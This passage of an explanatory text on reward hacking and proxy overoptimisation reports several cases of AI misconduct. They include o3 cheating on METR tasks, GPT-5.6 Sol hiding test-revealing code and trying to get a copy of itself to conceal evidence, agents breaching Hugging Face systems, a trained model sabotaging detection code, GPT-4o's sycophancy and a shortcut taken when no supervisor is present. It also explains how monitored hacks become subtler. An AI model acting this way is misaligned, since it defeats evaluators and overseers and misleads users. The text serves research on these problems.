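Here α (alpha) sets the early gain and β (beta) sets how quickly it erodes. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5 with a gain of 1.25, then falls to zero at d = 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using n up to 1,000, and it held in a later test with n up to 60,000.

Larger proxy models had a smaller β. More comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did barely better than chance. Normal, independent noise can't produce these curves, because with such noise the gold score would never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extreme values, as the policy's answers move outside the range on which the proxy was trained. Their gold model is a proxy for people, so the experiment leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what they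 want.

The same rise and fall appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on the comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, the formula from reinforcement learning also fitted these methods' results. Correcting for length changed the curves but did not prevent the decline.

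In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) worked out how the peak depends on the amount of data. They used a gold model with 70 billion weights and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion weights on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they drew 8,192 answers and measured how much gold reward the proxy's choices could gain. The peak gain grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this relationship explained 99.2% of the variation between models, compared with 57.1% for growth in direct proportion to the data.

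If the gain is proportional to that square root, using 500 times as many comparisons raises the highest achievable gain by only about 40%. Their theory also implies that the KL divergence a designer can safely allow grows with the logarithm of the data, so ten times as many comparisons allow only about 2.3 more units. When they made the comparisons noisy, flipping about a third of the labels, the formula fitted slightly less well, and a plain logarithm fitted just as well for the smallest proxy. They selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, and they have not tested the result with human judges.

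*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys other recent results, including one in which reward models that reason before they score did better than simpler ones on validation data, but the advantage shrank and often reversed once a policy trained against them. Accuracy on validation data is therefore a poor guide to whether a proxy will remain reliable when a policy is trained against it.

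### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It can begin with raters who prefer answers that support their views. The reward model then learns to score agreement highly, and the policy learns to agree. The survey cites a test of twelve models in which sycophancy grew with model capacity, and attributes this to more capable models being better at working out what the user believes.

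The best-documented case is the update OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025 to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. The rollback took about a day.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

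For example, suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 1 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.8 (all invented numbers). If the designer adds the ratings to the primary signal, the candid answer still wins by 1.5 to 1.4. If the designer instead leaves the ratings out and shrinks the primary signal to 70%, the candid answer wins by 0.7 to 0.42. If the designer adds the ratings and also shrinks the primary signal, the flattering answer wins by 1.22 to 1.2.

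OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those that could have blocked a launch measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the user results, a decision it later called wrong. The trial had measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data as the new reward, so the testers supplied the only independent evidence of the reward's errors.

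This account comes from OpenAI, which calls it an early assessment. The company published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so outsiders cannot tell how much the new signal contributed. In an earlier statement, reposted on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Any proxy involves this trade-off, here between a rating that is available at once and an effect on the user's life that is not.

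### The compression hypothesis

Wang, Tian and colleagues offer one explanation for all of these failures, which they call the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. People judge an answer by many qualities, such as truth, tone and safety, while an evaluator reduces them to a score that captures fewer. Some answers that differ in real worth therefore get the same score. According to the hypothesis, three forces then combine:

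1. Compression creates blind spots, where the score stays high although the real worth falls.
2. Optimisation pushes the policy into the blind spots, because a high score is easier to get there.
3. The evaluator and the policy adapt to each other in ways that preserve the blind spots.

Compression to a single number does harm when it loses distinctions that matter to the designer. Compression alone can't explain the whole problem, because a single reward can represent any goal that meets the five conditions in the last section, and two answers that the designer values equally should get the same score. The third force isn't necessary for harm either, since the gold score fell in the experiments of Gao and colleagues while the proxy stayed frozen.

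A simpler explanation is that evaluators make errors because they learn from limited data. To separate this from the compression hypothesis, one could build an artificial objective from ten known qualities and train some evaluators to detect all ten and others to detect only five or two. The evaluators would need to be equally accurate on ordinary answers, and giving the broader ones less data could achieve this. If compression causes the problem, policies trained against the narrow evaluators should peak sooner and get worse mainly on the qualities those evaluators can't detect. If all the policies decline alike, the decline depends on the amount of error rather than its source.

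The evidence slightly favours the rival explanation. Gao and colleagues found weak signs that reward models with the same validation loss hold up equally well under optimisation, whatever their size and data. Aouad and colleagues raised the peak by adding comparisons, without changing the evaluator's form. But neither experiment varied which qualities the evaluator could detect, so neither tests the hypothesis directly. Without such a test, the hypothesis can explain almost any failure after the fact, because one can always name a quality that the evaluator missed.

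The survey also calls the eventual fall in quality "a structural guarantee". This is too strong, since Kwa and colleagues proved that optimizing a proxy can keep helping indefinitely if its errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. They add that real errors probably aren't independent, so the fall may still be common.

### Light optimisation and other remedies

One reply is that a proxy does no harm if the designer doesn't optimise it too hard. *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that typical outputs avoid the problem, while optimising too hard leads to extreme ones. The curves support this, since the gold score always rose at first. Under the best-of-n formula, going half as far as the peak yields three quarters of the maximum gain.

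Light optimisation protects against a proxy that fails at the extremes, but a bias in the ordinary range does harm from the start. The health-care program is the clearest example. Its proxy was biased everywhere, so it was wrong for patients with ordinary scores as well as extreme ones. Light optimisation also does little about gaming, because people respond to a measure as soon as it affects them.

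Early stopping puts the reply into practice, but the designer has to know when to stop. The proxy score can't show this because it keeps rising after the peak. The experiments used the gold model to find the peak, whereas a real designer needs new human judgements. Training a small policy might locate the peak with less compute, since policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion weights peaked at almost the same distance, but two sizes are weak evidence.

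Gao and colleagues found that the usual penalty on the policy's KL divergence from its starting point acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the starting policy has a one-in-ten-million chance of giving an answer whose reward is mistakenly 10,000. Raising that chance to one in a thousand adds about 10 to the average reward, but the KL divergence is only about 0.008, less than a twentieth of that for best-of-2 sampling. The two reward models they tested appeared to have light tails, and a search for high-scoring text found nothing comparable to this example. Capping the reward would prevent this failure.

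An ensemble combines several reward models and discounts a score when they disagree. If a single proxy's errors vary as much as the true value, a score of 4 means an expected true value of 2. If four such proxies have independent errors, an average score of 4 means an expected true value of 3.2. But reward models trained on the same judgements share many of their errors. Ten predictors of medical cost would give similar scores and all underrate the need of Black patients. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles or more cautious scoring reduced over-optimisation. The title of one says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem.

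Fresh judgements address the failure at extremes most directly, because people compare the policy's current answers and a new reward model learns from those comparisons. Under the reinforcement-learning formula, splitting the same total distance into k rounds adds βd log k to the gold score. With four rounds, the gain at the old peak would be about 2.4 times as large. This calculation assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when the rounds become too short. The survey reports that in practice the benefit of retraining shrinks with each round.

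New judgements also have to come from people who can recognise the fault. More thumbs-up ratings would not have corrected GPT-4o's sycophancy, because many users liked answers that were bad for them. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials go well.

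## Reward misspecification and reward hacking

A reward is misspecified if it ranks even one pair of behaviours differently from the intended objective. For example, users' thumbs-up ratings can rank a flattering answer above a candid one when the designer wants the opposite order. Only the order matters, so doubling every reward does not affect whether the reward is misspecified.

Reward hacking is getting high reward through behaviour that fails the intended objective. A reward can be misspecified before anyone trains a system on it, but hacking occurs only if a system finds behaviour that the reward scores too highly. Researchers can prove mathematically when a reward and the intended objective must rank behaviours differently, but they need experiments to measure how often systems exploit the difference.

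### When a proxy can reverse the true ranking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the expected total of the true reward under a policy π, and J₂(π) the expected total of the proxy. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

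A proxy reward and the true reward are unhackable if they never rank two policies in opposite orders. The proxy can still give two policies the same expected return when their true returns differ.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner.

| Rooms cleaned | True reward | Proxy that pays for the attic only | Proxy that pays for attic and bedroom |
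|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose a cleaning robot's true reward is 1 for each room it cleans. If the proxy rewards only the attic, switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning the attic raises the proxy reward from 0 to 1 but lowers the true reward from 2 to 1. A proxy that gives 1 for each of two rooms never causes such a reversal between any of the eight possible sets of cleaned rooms. Ignoring small differences in value can also be safe. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. But if the kitchen is worth 3, this proxy gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, than for cleaning the kitchen alone.

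The two-room proxy is safe only if the robot's behaviour is deterministic. If the robot can also act at random, a worse policy can receive a higher proxy reward. For example, a policy that always cleans the kitchen has a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0. A policy that cleans the whole house with probability one sixth and otherwise does nothing has an expected true reward of only 0.5, but an expected proxy reward of 0.33.

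This construction works for policies that can choose at random between whole plans. Take the best and worst plans, and suppose both rewards agree on which they are. Under each reward, any policy is then exactly as good as some lottery between these two plans. If the odds differ between the true reward and the proxy, a lottery with odds in between is better than the policy under one reward and worse under the other. The construction fails only if the odds are the same under both rewards for every policy, in which case the two rewards rank all policies identically.

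Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger version for policies that choose afresh at each step. If a set contains some policy and all sufficiently small changes to its action probabilities, an unhackable pair of rewards must rank every policy in the set identically, unless one of the rewards gives them all the same value. The theorem still holds for policies that come close to the best proxy score and for nearly deterministic policies. A softmax policy gives every action some probability, so the theorem also covers the policies in the earlier section on reward, as long as the network is flexible enough to adjust those probabilities freely.

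Skalse and colleagues proved that a useful unhackable proxy exists for any finite set with at least two distinct policies, but this result needs a correction. If there are exactly two policies and the true reward prefers one, a proxy can only rank them the same way, reverse the ranking or make them tie. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the missing condition. If each policy is described by how often it takes each action in each state, the policies must not all lie on a single line, because a reward can only rise, fall or stay constant along a line.

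The same paper extends the definition to systems that plan with a model of their surroundings. In the earlier ball-throwing example, a forward model that stayed at v = 1 would rank a push of 2 above a push of 2/3, although only the weaker push would hit the target. A wrong model can therefore cause a reversal even when the designer has written the right reward. The researchers prove that such reversals are essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies.

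The strict definition of hackability makes the theorem less alarming than it first appears. It counts any pair of policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders, however small the difference and however unlikely training is to reach either policy. Skalse and colleagues concede that a dishwashing robot is unlikely to stumble on a solution to climate change, so a proxy that undervalues that behaviour does little harm. They also stress that a hackable reward doesn't guarantee hacking.

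*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a looser definition by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a reference policy, such as the system before training. It is hackable only if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. If the reference robot cleans each room half the time, its true reward is 1.5. The two-room proxy leads to a true reward of at least 2, so it is not hackable. The attic-only proxy is hackable because it can lead to a robot that cleans only the attic, for a true reward of 1. This definition is closer to what a designer needs to know, since it depends on whether training made things worse.

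### The boat race

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, describes the best-known case, an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race.

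The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing its movement so that they had reappeared each time it returned. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way and didn't finish the course, its average score was about 20% higher than that of human players.

DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward, meant to help the agent towards finishing, that changed which policy was best. By the theorem on shaping, a bonus based on a potential, such as distance along the course, would have given the agent no net gain for going in a circle. But Clark and Amodei used the game's ordinary score, which the game's developers had designed for people. Most people want to win the race anyway, so the developers did not have to consider what the score would reward in a player who didn't.

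### Capability and sudden failure

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether better agents hack their rewards more. They designed nine deliberately misspecified rewards in four simulators, covering road traffic, the response to COVID, insulin treatment and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each misspecified reward, scored them on the true reward, and varied the size of the networks by factors of 100 to 10,000.

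As the networks grew, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those it dropped suddenly at a certain size, when the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour.

| How the proxy differs from the true reward | Example from the traffic simulator | Cases in which the true reward fell |
|---|---|---|
| Same quantities, wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 1 of 4 |
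| Another quantity for the same idea | Average speed in place of commuting time | 3 of 4 |
| Right quantity, measured in too few places | Speed near one junction only | 1 of 1 |

Nine cases suggest that rewarding the wrong quantity does more harm than weighting the right quantities badly, but they are too few to establish a general rule.

In the traffic example, the agent controlled cars merging onto a highway full of simulated human drivers, and the proxy was average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, which raised the average speed. To illustrate with invented figures, if 20 cars on the highway drive at 28 metres per second while one car merges at 20, the average is 27.6. If the merging car stops instead, the others speed up to 30 and the average rises to 28.6, but the stopped car never arrives.

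In most cases the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, even for the trained agents, so the proxy was not obviously bad before the sudden drop. Training length mattered as well as network size. With one Riverraid proxy, larger networks did no harm, but longer training lowered the true reward.

In the insulin case, the larger networks lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar by giving more insulin. Pan and colleagues took monetary cost as the true reward, at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, and on that measure the larger networks did worse. A patient who cares only about health would consider them an improvement. Misspecification is always relative to someone's ranking of outcomes, and people can disagree about which ranking the designer should have intended.

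### Language models that cheat on tests

Unlike the boat agent, which knew nothing about races, modern language models can usually describe what the user wants, but some of them cheat anyway. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, collected examples in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program but instead looked up the answer that the scoring code had already computed and disabled part of the timing.

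These models received no reward for their test scores, but METR treats the cheating as evidence of what they learned from similar tasks in training, where cheating presumably earned reward.

The rate of cheating depended heavily on the task. An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, METR's general set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, cheating was more than 43 times as common, and on one task the model eventually cheated in every run. On RE-Bench the model could see the whole scoring function, which may have given it the idea of exploiting the function and made that easier to do. But the RE-Bench tasks were probably harder, and METR ran them with different supporting software, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

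METR then asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the fast program matched what the user intended, and it answered no every time. On some other tasks it consistently answered that its actions were acceptable. Adding an instruction not to cheat made almost no difference on a task where o3 cheated often. When the prompt described the work as helping scientists and having real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts. METR knows of only one person who cheated in this way on its tasks, although METR paid people for high scores. People had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

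METR's counts are probably too low. It found cases by inspecting unusually high scores and by having another model read the transcripts, and when it compared the two methods on one dataset, each missed cases that the other found.

Cheating can distort measurements of a model's abilities. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In some cases, the model's early submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests it would face.

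| How METR counted detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same transcripts. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several long tasks, which is why the interval in the second row is so wide. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Its view that the model was not far beyond its rivals rests on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

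Cheating can extend beyond the test, as in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents went outside the bounds of a security evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Hacking that spreads to other behaviour

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment on what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks and trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's production training that they knew could be exploited, and the model learned to cheat.

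At about the same point in training, the model also began to misbehave on tests unrelated to passing programming tasks. It cooperated with users who had harmful aims and reasoned about hiding its goals. When the researchers had it work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage that code in 12% of runs. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chat, but much of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

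One explanation is that the network learned from its pretraining text to associate cheating with other bad conduct, so an update that makes cheating more likely also makes the rest more likely. This is goal misgeneralisation with a faulty reward, since the reward never graded sabotage. The experiment shows that cheating can spread to other misconduct with real training tasks, but not how often this happens, because the researchers gave the network knowledge of the cheats and chose tasks that were vulnerable to them.

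### Language models in small worlds

Researchers can rarely observe a frontier model learning reward hacking from the beginning, so *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) used the AI Safety Gridworlds, a 2017 set of small puzzle worlds. Each world has an observed reward, which the agent receives, and some also have a hidden score for what the designer wants. Çağatan and Zhao converted the worlds to text and tested four large models without training them on the worlds. The prompts showed the grid and the possible actions but didn't explain the goal.

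In the Absent Supervisor world, a shortcut leads across a forbidden square, and the agent loses reward for using it only if a supervisor is present. GPT-5-mini had an average observed reward of 28.09 and a hidden score of 13.39, where about 40 is possible on each. In another world, Safe Interruptibility, Qwen3-235B-Thinking had a high hidden score of 41.27 because it didn't avoid the square that could switch it off. Its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the square for an object to collect, so a high hidden score can come from a misunderstanding.

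They then trained smaller models, with between 1.5 and 14 billion weights, on the observed reward. In Boat Race, which rewards the agent for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, the 7- and 14-billion-weight models learned to step on and off one tile, earning an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero. Without this training, Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps almost perfectly but earned an observed reward of only 24.07. If the two figures are comparable, the hack earned almost as much reward as the intended behaviour, and the trained models settled on whichever they found first.

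In Absent Supervisor, the hidden score depended on model size. It stayed near zero in the smallest models, reached about 10 in two of three runs with 7 billion weights, and reached about 25 with 14 billion weights, in runs that stopped early for lack of budget. The observed reward was about 15 points higher than the hidden score in both larger models. Training didn't close this gap, but the improvement in the hidden score at the larger sizes weakens the summary claim that optimising the reward fails to improve safety.

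Çağatan and Zhao attribute the problem to poor exploration, because a model that can already read the grid goes straight for the nearest reward and never tries the safe route. This fits Boat Race but can't fully explain Absent Supervisor, where the shortcut earns more reward when the supervisor is absent. An agent that explored perfectly would learn to take the long way under supervision and the shortcut without it. Finer credit for individual steps, longer memory, prompts that encouraged exploration and a bonus for varied outputs all failed to remove the problem, and none of them changed which behavior was rewarded.

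### Where the fault lies

The boat race invites a simple verdict, that the designers wrote a bad specification:

1. The game's score ranks circling in the lagoon above finishing the race.
2. Training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely.
3. The agent had no other information about what its designers wanted.
4. So the agent's behaviour followed from the score, and the fault lies with whoever chose it.

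Designers can fix the errors in a reward that training is likely to exploit, but they can't hope to remove all of them. Skalse and colleagues proved that any reward that differs from the intended ranking of policies is hackable over a rich enough set of policies, meaning that one policy can earn more reward than another while being worse by the intended ranking. They also point out that a reward for a narrow task is a proxy for everything else people care about, so it can always reward doing the task in a way that people would reject.

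The third step fails for o3, because the task description stated what the user wanted and the model could judge that its plan didn't fit. People who faced the same scoring rules, with money at stake, almost never exploited the code, so a scoring rule alone doesn't produce hacking. o3 acquired its disposition to hack in training, most likely because similar cheating was rewarded. The designer's instructions were adequate when METR tested the model, but the reward that shaped it earlier was not, so the model's misconduct probably began with the designer's grading.

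Another explanation is that designers mistakenly treat the written reward as complete. In 2017, researchers at Berkeley and OpenAI, including Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan, proposed an alternative called inverse reward design. It treats a reward function as only an observation about what the designer wants (Center for Human-Compatible AI [CHAI], 2017). The designer wrote a reward that worked in the training situations they had in mind.

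The method makes this precise with a model of the designer. The probability that a designer with a certain true objective writes a certain reward is proportional to

e^(β × V)

where V is how well, by the true objective, a system trained on that reward behaves in the training situations. The number β (beta) measures how carefully the designer chooses. Bayes' rule then turns the written reward into probabilities for the possible true objectives.

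Suppose a designer can write either a reward that makes a robot avoid grass or one that makes it seek grass. On the test map, the avoiding robot crosses no grass and the seeking robot crosses three squares. Let β = 1.

- If each square of grass truly costs 1 point, the two rewards are worth 0 and −3. The designer writes the avoiding reward with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻³), or about 95%.
- If each square is truly worth 1 point, the rewards are worth 0 and 3, and the probability falls to about 5%.

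A robot that starts with even odds that grass is bad, then receives a reward that makes it avoid grass, should end up about 95% sure of it. Suppose it then meets lava, which the written reward sets at 0 because no test map contained any. The value written for lava could not affect behaviour on the test map, so the 0 is no evidence of how bad lava is. If the robot gives a 50% chance to a true penalty of 100 points per square, the expected penalty is 50 for crossing one square of lava and about 4.5 for going round across five squares of grass. A robot that took the written reward as complete would cross the lava.

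Applied to the boat, the method would treat the score as evidence of the intended objective from races in which hitting targets and finishing went together. That evidence would leave open whether circling in a lagoon was desirable, so a cautious agent would avoid it. This works only if the agent's list of possible objectives, which someone has to supply, includes the right one, such as winning the race.

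Inverse reward design is meant for cases where an agent doesn't know what its designer intended, but o3 could already infer the intention from the request. The model lacked a tendency to act on that inference, and reinforcement learning won't create one while cheating earns more reward.

The main mistake with the boat was treating the reward as complete. With language models, the most damaging mistake is continuing to reward exploits during training, because that can teach a model to disregard an intention it understands. In both cases, the designer is better placed than the learner to correct the mistake. Stating the goal still helps, as the gridworld results show. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score in Boat Race rose from −9.06 to 21.96, but this was less than half the score of the related model that reasons at length and received no such instruction.

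### Better checks

The most direct remedy for reward hacking is to close the loophole. METR recommends using a monitor to find exploits and then correcting the scoring code, rather than penalising the model. A penalty applies only when the monitor catches the exploit.

Penalizing the reward hacks that a monitor catches can lead training to replace crude hacks with subtle ones. As an invented example, suppose an honest attempt earns an average reward of 0.3, an undetected hack earns 1, and a detected hack earns −1. If the monitor catches 90% of crude hacks, they earn −0.8 on average, so training removes them. If it catches only 20% of subtle hacks, they earn 0.6 on average, twice as much as honest attempts, so training favors them. METR cites experiments at OpenAI in which models learned to cheat in ways that were harder for the monitor to detect. Correcting the scoring code avoids this problem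 because hiding an exploit that no longer works earns nothing, but it doesn't fix loopholes that nobody has found.

Some good evidence supports monitoring models' reasoning without penalising it. METR wrote a classifier that looked for signs of cheating in models' written reasoning, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3. METR confirmed by hand that the classifier had identified real reasoning about hacks. In 2026 METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, and it credited OpenAI with not training against the model's reasoning and with monitoring the model's internal use. But in one incident that OpenAI reported, the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR warns that if a future model seems to misbehave much less, it may have learned to avoid detection.

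Monitors that use behaviour alone do worse. Pan and colleagues tested three simple detectors that flag problematic policies by how far their actions differ from those of a trusted policy. Each detector did well on some tasks, but on at least one task it ranked a problematic policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one less than 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

### Constrained updates

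Another approach restricts how training can change the weights. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, start with a short period of supervised training on clean data and record the main directions in which the weights move. During reinforcement learning, they keep only the part of each gradient that lies along those directions.

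One experiment trained a model with 3 billion weights on mathematics problems, with a loophole that let it earn reward without solving them. Under plain reinforcement learning, the proxy reward reached about 0.9 within 50 steps. The table gives the true reward, measured without the loophole.

| Method | Best during training | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
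| Penalising large gradients | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Favouring flat regions of the loss | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| 1 trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| 5 trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| 10 trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

The constraint prevented the collapse but raised the best result only from 0.505 to 0.541. A designer who could measure the true reward would have gotten most of the benefit by stopping plain training at its peak. Deng and colleagues call the work preliminary, and it covers one small model and one loophole. The method also depends on clean examples of good solutions, which are hardest to get for the tasks where designers most need a reward. Clark and Amodei had proposed a similar approach in 2016, learning from human demonstrations, reasoning that nearly everyone who plays CoastRunners tries to finish the race.

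### Prompts that change what a hack teaches

MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried a remedy, called inoculation prompting, that leaves the loophole open. They changed a line in the model's instructions during training to describe exploiting the tests as acceptable. The model still cheated in more than 99% of attempts, but misbehaviour on the other tests fell by 75% to 90%.

The reward and the cheating were the same in both conditions, so the difference must come from what the update strengthens. Training without the added line makes the network more likely to break its rules, whereas training with it makes the network more likely to do something its instructions allow, which carries over less to lying or sabotage.

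The remedy is also consistent with METR's finding that telling o3 not to cheat barely helped. A prompt given during training affects which habit the model forms, while one given afterward has to counteract a habit that the reward has already reinforced. Fixing the tests is still much better, because with the remedy alone the model doesn't learn to solve the problems. The remedy is most useful against loopholes that remain after a designer has closed all the known ones, provided that permission to exploit tests in training doesn't make the model more likely to exploit them elsewhere.

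## Objectives that are evolved or learned

A designer who can't write a good reward can search for one by simulating evolution, sweeping through thousands of candidates, or having a language model write and revise reward code. The network then learns from a signal that nobody wrote by hand, and the designer uses an outer test to select which signals to keep.

### Teaching signals from evolution

Natural selection gives an animal in effect one piece of feedback per lifetime, the number of its offspring. Its senses supply far more information, but *Learning and evolution* points out that this information indicates only very indirectly how well the animal is doing or what it should change. Evolution can address this by building in a mechanism, such as pain, that turns sensations into a training signal. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, call such a mechanism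 a motivation system and argue that it must evolve along with the behaviour it evaluates.

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, simulated this process in a small world with food and predators. Each creature had two networks. An evaluation network, with inherited weights that stayed fixed for life, turned what the creature sensed into a number rating its situation. An action network chose the creature's moves and learned from changes in that number. Suppose the evaluation network gives 0.3 to an empty field and 0.7 to a field with a plant. A step towards the plant raises the number by 0.4, so training makes that step more likely, whether or not plants are good to eat. Creatures that gathered enough energy reproduced, with mutations, and the others died.

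Ackley and Littman's simulation had no hand-written score for good behaviour. Populations that both learned and evolved survived to the end of the simulation more often than populations that did only one. When Ackley and Littman ran a well-adapted population far past the original time limit, it eventually died out. Over a long run, mutations can build good behaviour into the action network's starting weights. A creature can then thrive with a faulty evaluation network, and selection stops removing the faults.

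In 1993, Stefano Nolfi and Domenico Parisi evolved training targets instead of grades. Their auto-teaching network has two sets of output units that receive the same sensory input. One set controls the creature's movements, and the other produces targets for the first. Evolution sets the weights that produce these targets, and they stay fixed during the creature's life.

The simplest version has one input x, an acting unit y = wx and a teaching unit t = Wx. The error signal is (W − w)x, so the delta rule moves w towards W and stops there. Evolution could have started w at W and skipped the learning, so the arrangement is useful only if experience contributes something. With several inputs it does, because learning changes only the weights on inputs that the creature meets.

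Experience contributes more if the teaching unit and the acting unit receive input from different senses. Suppose poisonous berries always taste bitter, but are red in some valleys and green in others. The teaching unit receives taste and can supply a target of −1 for every bitter berry, while the acting unit receives only colour. In a valley where the poisonous berries are red, the acting unit's weight on red falls to −1. Evolution has built the link between bitterness and poison into the teaching unit because it holds in every valley, so the acting unit can learn the local colour from experience.

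Nolfi and Parisi also found that the best target for teaching a creature an action often differed from the action itself. A target changes the weights, but it also changes where the creature goes next, and so the experience it learns from. When Nolfi and Parisi let the targets change during the creature's life, the early targets mainly steered it towards useful experience, and the later ones mainly corrected its output.

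In *Evolving Self-taught Neural Networks* (2019), simulated agents competed for food, and those that combined evolution with self-teaching again beat those with only one of the two. In *Robustness in the long run*, Godzik, Schoenauer and Sebag found that a robot with an auto-teaching network can become unpredictable, even dangerous, when it runs for longer than its ancestors did during evolution. Selection acted only on behaviour within that period, so it had no influence on how the weights changed afterwards. The researchers propose training the network to predict what will happen instead, so that its predictions can be checked against what does happen.

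### The best reward for a limited agent

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) defines the optimal reward function for a given learning agent, set of environments and fitness function. The fitness function scores the agent's whole history, and the optimal reward function is the one that gives the highest average score when the agent learns from it in environments drawn from the set. The reward function does not have to resemble the fitness function.

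To test the idea, the researchers put an agent in a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rose by one for each time step in which the agent was not hungry. Drinking did not raise fitness directly, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat, and after a drink thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at each step. To find the best reward function, the researchers tried 3,240 of them, each giving a value to the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and let agents learn for 75,000 steps.

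| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent spends almost all its time in the top row, where thirst lowers the reward by an extra 0.04 per step. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone also penalised thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties worked. With a larger penalty, the agent stayed hydrated but ate too little. The bottom row oddly favours thirst, but those states are so rare that the values probably mean little.

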